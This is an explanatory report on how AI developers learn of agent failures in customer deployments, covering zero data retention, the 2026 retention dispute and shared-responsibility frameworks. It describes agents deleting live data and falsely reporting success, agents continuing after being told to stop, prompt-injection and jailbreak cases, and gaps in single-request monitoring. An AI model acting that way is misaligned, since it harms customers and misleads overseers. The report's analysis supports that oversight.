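# Customer self-reporting as the main way developers learn of AI agent failures in companies

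## What does it mean for customers to be the main source of incident reports?

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as editing code, running commands or changing records, over many steps. Companies use agents inside their own systems, and the agents sometimes fail, for example by deleting data, going beyond their instructions, or saying a task is finished when it is not. The developer, meaning the company that trained the underlying model, often keeps no record of what the agent did and learns of the failure only if the customer gets in touch. Self-reporting means a customer telling the developer about an incident in the customer's own deployment.

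### Agents and the companies behind them

A coding agent, such as Claude Code from the AI company Anthropic, works on software. A programmer describes a bug or a new feature in ordinary language, and the agent reads and edits the files, runs the tests, reads the results and tries again. A workflow agent works on business records, for example by sorting support tickets or updating a sales database. Once switched on, it can be triggered by a new email or a changed record with nobody watching. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agent products and classed 13 of them as enterprise workflow platforms. Coding is the bigger use so far. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls (single actions by an agent) on the company's public API, its interface for programmers.

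An agent can involve up to four parties. The developer trains the model, and a cloud platform, such as Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft Foundry, may host it. A tool maker builds an agent product on the model and sells it. The customer, often called the deployer in laws, runs the agent in its own work. One company can fill several of these roles, as Anthropic does with Claude Code, and some customers build their own agents without a tool maker. Almost all the products that Staufer and colleagues indexed run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, so a flaw in one model can appear in many tool makers' products.

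Each party ends up with a different piece of the record:

| Party | What it contributes | What it typically has on record after a run |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model | How it trained the model and which version ran; prompts and responses for a limited time, or none of that text under zero data retention |
| Cloud platform | Servers that host the model | Whatever its own retention terms allow, where it handles the data in the developer's place |
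| Tool maker | The agent's standing instructions, its connections to tools, its approval prompts | Its own code and settings; session histories, if its product stores them |
| Customer | The task, the data, the passwords and permissions | Command histories, database logs, backups, and what its staff saw happen |

Nobody in the chain sees all four rows. Staufer and colleagues describe a deployed workflow agent as a joint product of the platform and the business that configures it, where neither can fully see what the other contributed.

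### Retention, control and failure

Under zero data retention (ZDR), the developer does not keep prompts or responses after processing a request, with narrow exceptions. Anthropic undertakes in *API and data retention* not to store either "at rest" after it returns the response. It may still keep material where the law requires, and it can hold the text of sessions that its automated safety systems flag for up to two years. OpenAI by default keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and ZDR removes customer content from those logs. Both companies require customers to get approval for ZDR, and OpenAI makes approved customers responsible for any legally required reporting.

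A customer-controlled deployment is an agent whose tools, logs or model run on infrastructure that the customer owns or rents. People tend to confuse this with zero data retention (ZDR), which limits what the developer stores, not where the agent acts. Claude's tools for running shell commands and editing files work in the customer's environment whether or not the customer has ZDR. Anthropic receives the command as text, but learns its effect only if the agent includes the result in its next request. A company that runs an openly downloadable model on its own servers need not send the developer anything.

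An agent failure is a harmful or unauthorised action that an agent takes and its user did not intend. Misuse is harmful use that a person intends, including use of stolen credentials. This distinction matters because the checks that developers keep running under zero data retention (ZDR) exist mainly to enforce their usage policies, and an honest user whose agent wipes the wrong table hasn't violated those policies.

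An incident is an agent failure or misuse that caused harm, and a near miss is one that could have but did not. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses a similar pair of terms from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. In the OECD's terms, an "incident" leads to harm to people, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment, and a "hazard" could plausibly lead to an incident. Incidents and near misses are harder to tell apart in a real workplace than these definitions suggest.

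### One deleted table

A fictional freight company has bought a coding agent from a tool maker, which sends the agent's requests to a developer's model under zero data retention (ZDR).

An engineer asks the agent to remove tables from the test database that no code uses any more. The agent finds a database address in a settings file, but the address is for the live database. It searches the code for mentions of a table of delivery disputes and finds none, because the billing job that reads the table is in a different repository. So it issues the command to drop the table. The tool maker's software runs that command on the engineer's laptop, with the engineer's credentials, and the agent reports that it removed the unused tables and that all tests pass.

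The developer's servers handled all of this as a series of requests. Each request contained the conversation so far, and each response contained the next command. A real-time classifier, an automated check that scores text during processing and needs no stored record, may have checked the command that caused the damage. It would have looked like an ordinary database command, the kind engineers issue every day. The developer kept none of the text after the last response.

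On Wednesday morning the billing job fails. A second engineer finds the missing data and restores the table from Monday night's backup. The backup doesn't include Tuesday's entries, so two colleagues retype them from emails. By lunch everything works, and the team has to decide whether this was an incident and whether to tell anyone. The company lost a day's records for a few hours and staff spent time recovering them, which is harm on a strict reading, but a tired team lead might well call it a near miss or an ordinary problem.

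The news can stop at five points on its way to the developer.

1. **Nobody notices.** Had the billing job run once a quarter, the last backup with the table in it might have expired before anyone went looking. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders could detect AI systems that slip out of human control, found that people review an agent's output less critically as the agent proves useful, and lose track of what it has done.
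2. **Nobody traces the damage to the agent.** The freight company's database log names the engineer, whose account the agent was using. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sends email with no structured log and queries customer records with no approval step, gaps that can make later accountability impossible. Some companies do not even know which agents they have: in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), a survey that the security vendor Token Security paid for, 82% of organisations had discovered unknown agents in the past year.
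3. **Nobody escalates it.** The engineer has already fixed the problem. Telling the security team means filling in a form and explaining why an agent had live credentials. The industry group CoSAI, in CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), lists "Reporting issues or anomalies" among the duties of users, but also warns that the response stalls when nobody owns detection and repair.
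4. **The company does not send it outside.** The security team may investigate thoroughly and file everything internally. A useful report would contain table names, code and perhaps clients' details. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) separates the evidence that a company logs in order to reconstruct an incident from the information it discloses in a report, since the report itself can leak secrets. A company can do the first well and never do the second.
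5. **The company tells the tool maker, and the tool maker does not pass it on.** This is the natural place to complain, since the tool maker sent the invoice. The customer may not know which model did the work; HubSpot's agent builder, for one, selects the model automatically. The tool maker adds a confirmation prompt before any command that drops a table, thanks the customer and closes the ticket. For its own product that is a sensible repair. Other tool makers that use the same model hear nothing.

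A report from a customer that buys directly from the developer skips the fifth point, but any other report has to get past all five. Each point lowers the reporting rate (the share of all incidents that reach the developer as reports) by a little or a lot.

### What the developer loses

Without a report, the developer cannot reproduce the failure. According to Ezell and colleagues, an investigator needs logs of the agent's inputs, reasoning and actions; documentation of the system, including the exact model version; and details of the tools, including permissions and errors. In the freight company's case, the customer and the tool maker hold the logs and tool details, while the developer holds the model's documentation, so neither side can investigate much alone. Ezell and colleagues accept that a fuller investigation may not be possible under zero data retention (ZDR).

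Anthropic has twice described how much it depends on users to report failures, and zero data retention (ZDR) was not the obstacle in either case. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes bugs that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025. One bug sent requests to the wrong servers and, in the worst hour, affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic's evaluations did not capture the decline that users were describing. Its privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed, particularly those that users had not submitted as feedback.

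The second case came in spring 2026, when three changes made Claude Code worse. One change had a bug that kept discarding the agent's earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour, so the agent continued working with less and less memory of why it had made its earlier choices. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, neither staff use nor evaluations reproduced the reported problems at first. Anthropic says it was able to find and fix the faults because of users who sent reports through the /feedback command or posted reproducible examples online.

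These were product and infrastructure bugs, very different from an agent deleting a table, and they affected so many people that complaints accumulated. A single deleted table at one freight company would not produce many complaints. If Anthropic needed users' examples to identify such widespread faults, it is hard to see how a developer would find rare, local ones without customers' help.

The developer also loses the chance to warn other customers. *Deviant Machines* (2026) reports that OpenAI, which held its own agents' activity logs, was working through "petabytes" of them and notifying dozens of third parties. The developer of the freight company's agent, by contrast, has no such logs, so it can't look for other companies with the same problem.

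The developer could also use a decent report to test the model itself. For example, it could recreate a settings file that points at a live database and a table with no visible users, then count how often the model drops the table without asking. It could train the model not to do this. It could also compare its earlier laboratory evaluations, which in effect predict how the model will behave in real offices, with reports of what happened there, which could prove the prediction wrong. That comparison should include near misses, and *Deviant Machines* argues for counting contained cases as well as failures.

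### The other channels

Developers also have their own monitoring. Even under zero data retention (ZDR), Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, though not the text that produced them. But even the text may not show what an agent did. When Anthropic analysed nearly a million tool calls for its autonomy study, it could not reliably link separate API requests into one agent's session, or tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered went through. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that companies monitoring one agent may not see harm further downstream, such as when that agent passes a malicious prompt to another.

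A developer's own employees also use the product. After the 2026 faults, Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code. That should help, but they still don't use it on customers' systems, such as a freight company's billing system. Consumers send feedback through commands and thumbs-down buttons, which is good for catching faults that affect everyone.

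Outside researchers find some problems before anyone is hurt. In the EchoLeak case, they showed that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw after they reported it. Other researchers study chatbot transcripts that people share publicly. *Signals in the Noise* cites the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that collected over 183,000 of these transcripts and identified 698 credible incidents related to scheming by AI systems. Both groups need either a product they can test or a published transcript, and they have neither for the freight company's session.

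The remaining sources are the press and social media. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites two well-known cases, both known from posts on X, in which the coding agent Replit deleted a live database and an agent called OpenClaw deleted an inbox. The agents' own users wrote both posts, so these reports also depended on customers choosing to speak up. Public incident databases record harms only after they become public, and the same paper notes that nobody collects the subtler failures that companies discover internally.

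### How far the claim reaches

The claim that customers are the "main" channel applies to agent failures in companies when the developer keeps no text or the evidence is on the customer's side. It does not cover consumer accounts, and it is weaker for misuse, which developers actively look for, and for companies on standard terms. Anthropic keeps commercial customers' Claude Code data for 30 days by default, so it may still have the record if a customer complains within that time.

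Fewer deployments now go unrecorded. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* has required 30-day data retention for the company's most capable models on every platform, and customers cannot use them under zero data retention (ZDR) without express authorisation. But Anthropic introduced the rule to find patterns of misuse, and by default none of its staff can read the stored conversations. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the data stays with the cloud provider. If the freight company's agent had run on one of these models, the record of the deletion could have been stored for thirty days and then erased without anyone reading it.

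The argument that customers are the main source is based on who holds the records, so it doesn't imply that customers report often. A count of how developers first heard of each failure would be better evidence, and it could show that developers learn of more failures from the press or outside researchers than from customers.

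## What can a developer still see under zero retention?

The customer's retention terms, the model and the company that hosts it determine how much of an agent's run a developer can see. When the freight company's agent issued the command to drop the table of delivery disputes, the model generated that command on the developer's servers, so the text was there at least briefly. The retention terms determine what remains an hour or a month later.

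### One request under each arrangement

Under its default API terms, OpenAI stores the command and the conversation that led to it in 30-day abuse-monitoring logs, along with any scores from automated classifiers. It can keep them longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services or other people. OpenAI often holds a second copy as well, because many features work only if its servers store data between requests. OpenAI calls this data application state, and the Responses API, which programmers can use to build agents, keeps it for 30 days by default.

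Modified Abuse Monitoring, which OpenAI must approve, removes customer content from the abuse logs but does not affect application state. Zero data retention (ZDR) also turns off storage on the Responses API, even if the customer's code requests it. An agent's run under Modified Abuse Monitoring may therefore still be on OpenAI's servers weeks later, and a customer who complained before it was deleted could probably point to it, whereas under ZDR there would be no stored run to point to.

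Zero data retention (ZDR) has several gaps that concern agents. OpenAI lists its agents endpoint, the address where programs send agent requests, as ineligible for ZDR. Logs there are kept for 30 days, and application state is kept until someone deletes it. OpenAI warns that ineligible features may store state even when a customer has ZDR switched on. At Anthropic, files uploaded through the Files API stay until the customer deletes them, and answers in a fixed data format can leave cached data for up to 24 hours. Anthropic's ZDR does not cover beta products unless Anthropic and the customer agree otherwise.

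Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the six models to which the company's 30-day retention rule now applies by default: Claude Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2, which only approved partners can use, and Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, which are generally available.

| Arrangement | Text the developer holds afterwards | Who else may hold it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, default terms | Prompts and responses for up to 30 days | The customer, if it keeps logs |
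| OpenAI, Modified Abuse Monitoring | None in abuse logs; application state for 30 days or until deletion, depending on the feature | The customer |
| OpenAI, ZDR | None on eligible endpoints, except images flagged as possible child abuse | The customer |
| Anthropic, ZDR on older models | None, except flagged sessions for up to two years | The customer |
| Anthropic Covered Model, bought directly, default terms | Prompts and responses for at least 30 days | The customer |
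| Anthropic Covered Model on Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, default terms | None in Anthropic's own storage | The cloud platform for at least 30 days, and the customer |
| Open weights on the customer's servers | None | The customer |

On Microsoft Foundry, retention applies to a whole Azure subscription, so Anthropic tells customers with zero data retention to create a separate subscription for Covered Models. The same company may then run one agent that leaves a 30-day record and another that leaves none, and the staff using them may not know which agent leaves a record.

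The last row of the table covers open-weight models, which anyone can download. The developer sees the least in this case and cannot even count how often the model runs.

### What remains without the text

ZDR covers customer content but not what OpenAI calls system data, which includes account information, usage statistics, billing records, support requests and other data that contain no prompts or responses. For the freight company, that might amount to an account name, a model version and the volume of text that went in and out on Tuesday. A sudden jump in usage could reveal an agent stuck in a loop, but it wouldn't reveal one that deleted a database table, because that command is only a few words long. If the freight company did complain, OpenAI could keep the complaint, because support requests count as system data.

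The developer also keeps the output of its real-time classifiers. Under existing ZDR terms, OpenAI's automated systems check each interaction during processing and can send the company a signal indicating the type of activity. Anthropic stores its classifiers' results without the text. For the command to drop the table, the developer would have only the classifier result, which would almost certainly be "no violation".

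Under ZDR, OpenAI keeps customer content in only one case, when its classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material in an image. American law requires providers to report apparent material of this kind, so OpenAI scans every image and file that customers send to its main endpoints and keeps flagged images for manual review. The scan includes screenshots from agents that operate a computer, but it is unrelated to the agent failures discussed here.

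The fullest record of a run is usually telemetry, the log that software produces about its own operation, and it goes to the customer. According to an answer on Microsoft's question-and-answer site about ZDR for OpenAI models on Azure, ZDR does not affect application logs, traces recorded with the open standard OpenTelemetry, stored files, chat histories or anything else the customer's own program saves. The answer adds that optional Foundry features, including agents, may store data by design, and recommends that customers who need strict zero retention avoid features that depend on stored state. This is awkward for anyone running an agent, since an agent working through a long task needs to store its progress somewhere, and under strict ZDR it has to do so on the customer's side.

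Tool use can scatter the record of an agent's work further. When an agent calls another company's remote tool server, that company's retention policy applies to the data it receives. An agent's files in a temporary container on OpenAI's machines disappear when the container expires.

### Checks on one request at a time

A real-time classifier has to judge each request as it arrives, because under ZDR the text isn't kept afterwards. This works when a single request contains the whole offence, such as a request for help making a pathogen, but it works badly when the harm lies in a pattern across requests. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reports another example, which Aleah Houze,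 OpenAI's head of product policy, gave to reporters. In it, someone asks in one conversation about the weaknesses in a company's software, and in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect.

Stored history lets a classifier combine weak evidence from many questions. Suppose that a certain kind of question is 1.5 times as common among attackers as among honest users, and that the questions are independent of one another. One such question multiplies the odds that the user is an attacker by only 1.5, but twelve from the same account multiply them by 1.5 to the twelfth power, or about 130. Without stored history, the classifier has to assess each question separately, so it can never raise the odds by more than a factor of 1.5.

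An agent's requests are a partial exception because each one usually repeats the conversation so far, so a check on the fortieth request may also cover the thirty-nine steps before it. But agents on long tasks often replace earlier messages with a summary to save space, and they may split work between several sessions or hand parts of it to other agents. Suppose the engineer at the freight company wrote "leave the live database alone" at ten o'clock, and the agent's noon summary left that out. Every request after noon would look fine by itself, and only a system that still had the morning's text could detect that the agent was disobeying an instruction.

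A check on a single response also misses the command's result, because the classifier scores the command before the customer's machine runs it.

### The retention dispute of 2026

Anthropic acted on this problem first, with its 30-day rule of 9 June 2026, which applied to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 even for customers with ZDR agreements. The rule changed nothing for consumers or for companies on ordinary terms, because Anthropic already kept their text. Anthropic said that some attacks become visible only across many requests, and gave state-sponsored espionage and data extortion as examples. Automated systems would scan the stored text. A few approved reviewers could open a conversation only through a controlled path, for instance after an automated flag, and a log they could not alter would record each access.

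In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and would pose "real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)".

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* (2026) reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5. It also reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of AI reasoning, would not run its verified tests on the model because doing so would expose its private questions. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* says banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing proprietary data would violate privacy frameworks and the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. That claim is too broad, since the GDPR lets a supplier store personal data under suitable terms. In Anthropic's own account,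 which is more modest and easier to believe, customers complained that each new company holding sensitive data requires them to notify their own clients, change contracts, and adopt new rules for storage and audits.

On 19 August, OpenAI took the opposite position in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), promising to keep offering ZDR. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across related requests while the text stays in storage the customer controls. A second version, then in development, would keep the text on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys the customer holds. OpenAI said, without naming anyone, that some recent deployments had forced customers to let their provider retain sensitive content.

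A day later Bloomberg reported that Anthropic was about to soften its rule. Anthropic made the official announcement on 1 September, alongside Fable 5.1. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a design much like OpenAI's. Automated systems examine a rolling window of traffic, and customers can keep the stored text in their own accounts at Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Anthropic says it worked on the design with more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. Customers choose separately whether to own the storage, manage the encryption keys and have fully automated review. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the cloud provider bills the customer for storage.

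According to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a summary of OpenAI's implementation guide by the consultancy Convective, OpenAI began rolling out its system on 22 September. By that account, the system saves an interaction only when a safety classifier refers it or a sampling rule selects it. The system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's Amazon or Azure storage, where they must stay for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index and a pointer to the record, but no copy.

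OpenAI also allows itself exceptions to zero data retention (ZDR). According to its API documentation, it may make particular models ineligible for ZDR for particular customers after written notice. In one variant, OpenAI then holds the content in encrypted logs that no person reviews unless the law requires it. In another, called Safety Retention, its staff may read content that classifiers flag, but OpenAI limits this variant to cases where it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. The two companies' positions are closer than the August headlines suggested, since both want some text kept for about a month and they disagree mostly about who holds it.

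Kovacs (2026) reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, that Anthropic had designated Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as Covered Models that month and that Enterprise Frontier Safeguards had entered public beta the same month. At the start of December, the default retention period for Covered Models was still 30 days. Meanwhile, eligible customers can use the three Fable models under zero data retention for internal business applications. Anthropic describes this option as a temporary bridge to the new system and may withdraw it. Some tool makers may offer the same option to their business customers, on terms agreed with Anthropic.

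Anthropic introduced retention because it believed that checks on single requests were not enough for models this capable. But when an eligible customer uses Fable 5.2 under interim ZDR and has not yet joined the beta, Anthropic again has only those checks and whatever its enforcement systems can do without stored text. Anthropic seems to have decided that a temporary gap was better than losing these customers.

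### The case for keeping text away from the developer

The designs make it harder to learn from agent failures, but there are strong reasons for them. An agent at a law firm handles privileged documents, and one at a drug company may read safety reports about individual patients. According to Anthropic, many of its customers work under rules that tightly govern who may see such material, and their own reviewers already have the training and clearance to review it. Even a careful reviewer at the developer would be another outsider with access to it.

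Thieves can also steal stored text, and courts can demand it. In The New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased themselves. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* recounts that OpenAI said zero-data-retention customers were unaffected because it had never had their data. A promise to limit who may read a log doesn't give that kind of protection, because the supplier still has the log and can be made to hand it over.

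A developer gains no visibility into a customer who refuses its retention terms. That customer may stay on an older model under ZDR, go to a competitor, or download an open model and run it in-house, where the developer sees nothing. One of the firms Anthropic quotes says the new safeguards let it use AI in parts of its business where it previously could not. If monitoring with limited visibility brings such work under some automated check, it may catch more than a stricter rule that customers with sensitive work avoid.

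It is harder to judge how private the new systems are. The company's software has to decrypt text to scan it, even if no employee can see it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, written before OpenAI's technical details appeared, criticized both companies for not explaining how this would work, publishing an independent audit or disclosing their criteria for calling something unsafe. Sai Deep Tetali, an engineer at OpenAI, argues that technical guarantees can do better than policy promises. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali points to confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even from the operator of the machine, and remote attestation, which lets an outsider verify what software the machine is running. Tetali also lists remaining difficulties, including appeals, incidents and software updates.

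### Who receives the alert

If one of these systems flags something at the freight company, under OpenAI's design the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI gets its category and severity. OpenAI can use that signal to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate in its own records. OpenAI's staff see the text only if the customer chooses to share it to support an appeal or explanation.

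Anthropic says its systems instead send flags directly to the customer, whose staff handle them, and Anthropic's employees don't have to review them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* concludes that the customer now has to staff the alert queue.

Anthropic keeps the results of its real-time classifiers, which check single requests and, like its enforcement systems, cover all traffic. For the new alerts about patterns, Anthropic does not state in its announcement whether it also receives a copy of each alert, its category or even a count of alerts. Help Net Security writes that nobody at Anthropic reads the flag, but Anthropic's own wording, "not required", is weaker and leaves room for review in some cases. Fully automated review is an option that customers have to choose. A security chief at Wells Fargo, whom Anthropic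 quotes, says that the bank keeps custody of the data while Anthropic "operates the detection". Anthropic could therefore presumably count how often the detector fires, but that is an inference from the design, and Anthropic has not promised such a count.

Even alerts without content would be useful, because a developer could count them. If OpenAI received 400 alerts in a month for agents that ignored an instruction to stop, and 900 the month after a new model came out, it would have good reason to suspect the model even if no customer had reported a problem. But it could not reproduce the failures without the prompts, tool outputs and settings, which only customers could supply.

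Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the supplier to hold the alert. This Chinese trade article was published before Anthropic changed course, and since September Anthropic has moved the case to the customer as well. Gogia also cautions that OpenAI's system detects misuse and does not give a company a forensic record. Convective's description supports this, because if the system stores only referred and sampled interactions, most steps of an ordinary agent run will be missing from the bucket.

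### Misuse and agent failure

Both companies mention agents that go wrong on their own, OpenAI more explicitly. To explain why it needs to look across requests, OpenAI gives the example of a system that becomes misaligned with its user's intent "by continuing to act after being told to stop", and adds that wider context helps keep agents within their intended authority. However, when OpenAI describes what its monitoring will detect, it refers to potential misuse. The announcement does not list the alert categories, so readers cannot tell whether any of them covers disobedient agents.

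Anthropic begins its announcement by citing the potential for "both misuse and autonomous misbehavior". It then lists signals such as efforts to build the means for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and evidence of leaked or stolen customer credentials. The list starts with "including", so there may be others. Anthropic also mentions agents that autonomously engage in destructive behaviour. Help Net Security takes this to mean failures distinct from human abuse, but Anthropic describes the agents as part of sophisticated cyberattacks, which suggests deliberate use more than an accident. Coverage of the November beta has the same ambiguity. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) has "rogue AI" in its headline and "AI misuse detection" in its summary.

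On this evidence, both systems look mainly for misuse, though OpenAI has said that it sees agent failure as part of the problem. The emphasis is understandable, because misuse is easier to define from outside the company using the agent. A request for help with malware is suspicious in nearly any company, but whether an agent has exceeded its authority depends on what it was allowed to do. That may be written in a ticket, agreed in a meeting, or obvious only to the person who set up the database.

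Some failures show in the text. If a user writes "stop" and the agent issues five more commands, a monitor with access to the whole session can detect the conflict. It can also detect when an agent reports that all tests pass but the test output a few lines earlier shows two failures. A developer could build a detector for such contradictions and run it inside the customer's storage, under the same privacy rules as the misuse checks. It would raise some false alarms, for example when the user had changed their mind by telephone, but the customer's staff could clear those quickly.

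The freight company's failure is harder to detect. Nothing in the conversation identified the address in the settings file as the live database or mentioned the billing job in another repository. Stored history does not help much. In the earlier calculation, twelve questions, each a weak clue, added up to strong evidence because attackers asked such questions more often than honest users did. Commands that drop an unused table are about as common in runs that go well as in runs that go badly, so even twelve of them leave the odds roughly unchanged.

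The billing job's error message on Wednesday morning would have exposed this failure, but it appeared in the freight company's own systems after the agent's session had ended. No retention setting at the developer would have captured it. Even if the developer had kept every prompt and response for 30 days, it would have seen only a successful clean-up until somebody at the freight company reported the problem.

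## Who is responsible for noticing and reporting a failure?

After the billing job failed, the freight company held most of the evidence: the database log, the backup, and the engineer's memory of what the agent had been asked to do. Whether the company had a duty to report the failure to anyone outside depends on how the firms behind an agent divide their responsibilities. Most attempts to divide them use an idea from cloud computing called shared responsibility.

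SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* describes how early cloud customers often assumed that Amazon would safeguard their data because it was in Amazon's cloud. Amazon taught them that the vendor secures the cloud and the buyer secures whatever it puts there. The division depends on the kind of service, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Burdens and Benefits of Shared Security Responsibility Model (SSRM) in Cloud Computing*. A company that rents bare servers looks after nearly everything that runs on them, one that rents a platform for building applications looks after less, and one that rents a finished application looks after little more than its own users and data.

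Agents fit this scheme badly because they choose their own steps. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* divides an agent into four parts: the model, a "harness" of instructions and guardrails, the tools, and the environment where the agent runs. The agent's behaviour depends on all four, and no single company had chosen the combination that made the freight company's table disappear.

### Five layers, one accountable party

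The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) approved its shared-responsibility framework on 26 May 2026. In its announcement, CoSAI (2026) lists Anthropic, Meta, Cisco and IBM among the contributors. The framework divides an AI system into five layers:

| Layer | What it covers | Who is accountable |
|---|---|---|
| AI Business and Usage | Governance, legal compliance, decisions about where to use AI | Customer |
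| AI Information | Data, and which data an agent may reach | Customer and developer |
| AI Application | The product built on the model, with its guardrails | Tool maker |
| AI Platform | The services that run the model | Cloud platform and developer |
| AI Model Provider | Training, testing and documentation of the model | Developer |

Some layers have two names because CoSAI's main rule is that each activity within a layer should have exactly one accountable party. The accountable party answers for the result, even if another company does the work.

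CoSAI illustrates the rule with a prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material the model reads. The attack gets past a customer-service chatbot's guardrails and exposes personal data from a connected database. The developer is accountable for the model's susceptibility to such attacks and for documenting its known weaknesses. The cloud platform is accountable for the isolation that limits the damage. The tool maker should have built guardrails and access controls that kept the chatbot away from the data. The company using the chatbot should have classified the data, decided what the chatbot could reach, and maintained incident-response procedures.

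This is better than everyone blaming each other, but the developer can document only the weaknesses it knows about. In this example, the company using the chatbot is responsible for the incident procedures, and CoSAI does not include a step in which that company tells the developer what happened.

The rest of the framework has the same gap. CoSAI expects users to report anomalies but doesn't say to whom or in what form. Its sample escalation ladder starts with an automated nudge for a minor breach and ends with an emergency shutdown ordered by the chief information security officer or another executive. Developers must inform customers by publishing vulnerability disclosures, and cloud platforms must notify them of incidents on the platform.

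CoSAI also shifts accountability as agents become more independent. When a person starts or approves every action, the user or the user's company is accountable for it. When the agent works under approved plans or active supervision, accountability moves to the tool maker. For the most autonomous agents, the tool maker shares accountability with the company that supplies the agent platform, which is hard to reconcile with the rule of one accountable party. Accountability does not move to the model's developer at any level.

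A customer could fill the gap itself. CoSAI's implementation plan gives companies 90 days to write responsibility tables into their supplier contracts, document how they escalate problems, and test their coordination with suppliers. A duty to tell the developer about failures would fit easily into such a contract, but the customer would have to think of adding it.

### The agent owner

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry body that publishes security standards, already had a matrix that divided 247 control objectives for AI among five roles, roughly the developer, the cloud platform, the tool maker, the customer, and a provider of orchestration services that link models to applications. In June 2026, the CSA's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* extended the matrix to agents. It introduces an "Agent Owner" who is ultimately accountable for everything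 the agent does and cannot delegate that accountability, even when the agent hands work to other agents.

When a company runs an agent in its own business, the owner would presumably be that company, the developer's customer. Someone harmed by the agent would find this simpler than CoSAI's scheme, because there is only one party to approach. But it could make it harder to learn from failures, since a developer might reasonably treat every failure as the owner's concern.

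The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) comes closer than CoSAI to asking for reports to the developer. Under its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), an auditor checks whether the customer's incident plan covers notifying "impacted service providers", and the examples include model providers. This guidance for auditors calls for a communication plan but sets no deadline for any particular report. The word "impacted" is also ambiguous. When a table disappears from a freight company's database, the developer loses nothing, so the company could conclude that no provider was affected.

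Under another item in the same guidelines, auditors look for a process to escalate anomalies to upstream providers "when necessary". The preceding item is about sharing monitoring results with "AI Customers using the application", which makes sense only for the company that supplies the application. The escalation item therefore seems to have been written for tool makers, even though it appears in the customers' guidelines.

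The guidelines cover the form of a report in less detail than the records behind it. Under the guidelines, customers log the agent's outputs with the model version, the time and the user, and keep incident records in which they look for recurring causes. A breach notice should describe, among other things, which customer information and business services the breach affected. That helps the people affected, but a developer would need the logs to reproduce the failure.

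### What the contracts require

Neither framework binds a company until a contract or a law adopts it, and CoSAI expressly leaves liability and remedies to contracts and regulation.

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement required a customer to "promptly notify" OpenAI of unauthorised access to the customer's account or to OpenAI's services. OpenAI has since replaced that version, but the agreement that the US government's purchasing agency approved in April 2026 contains the same sentence (OpenAI, 2026). The clause clearly covers a thief using a stolen password. It would not cover the freight company's agent, which was authorised to use the model. The agent lacked permission to delete from the live database, but that database belongs to the freight company, not to OpenAI.

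The section on agents in OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, makes customers responsible for what an agent does on their behalf. Customers decide what access, authority and instructions the agent gets. They must provide oversight suited to the task and its possible consequences, including reviewing the agent's actions, so noticing a failure is their job. The section's duty to report errors concerns purchases and payments, and customers must report those errors to the bank or payment provider.

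A separate agreement covers personal data. Under a clause that ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, quotes from OpenAI's data processing addendum, OpenAI must notify customers "without undue delay" of security incidents affecting their personal data. Together, OpenAI's documents produce this pattern:

| What happened | Who must tell whom |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to the customer's account | The customer tells OpenAI |
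| A security incident affects the customer's personal data | OpenAI tells the customer |
| An agent makes a mistaken payment | The customer tells the bank or payment provider |
| A third party sues the customer and the customer wants OpenAI to cover the claim | The customer tells OpenAI |
| The customer disputes an invoice | The customer tells OpenAI within 30 days |
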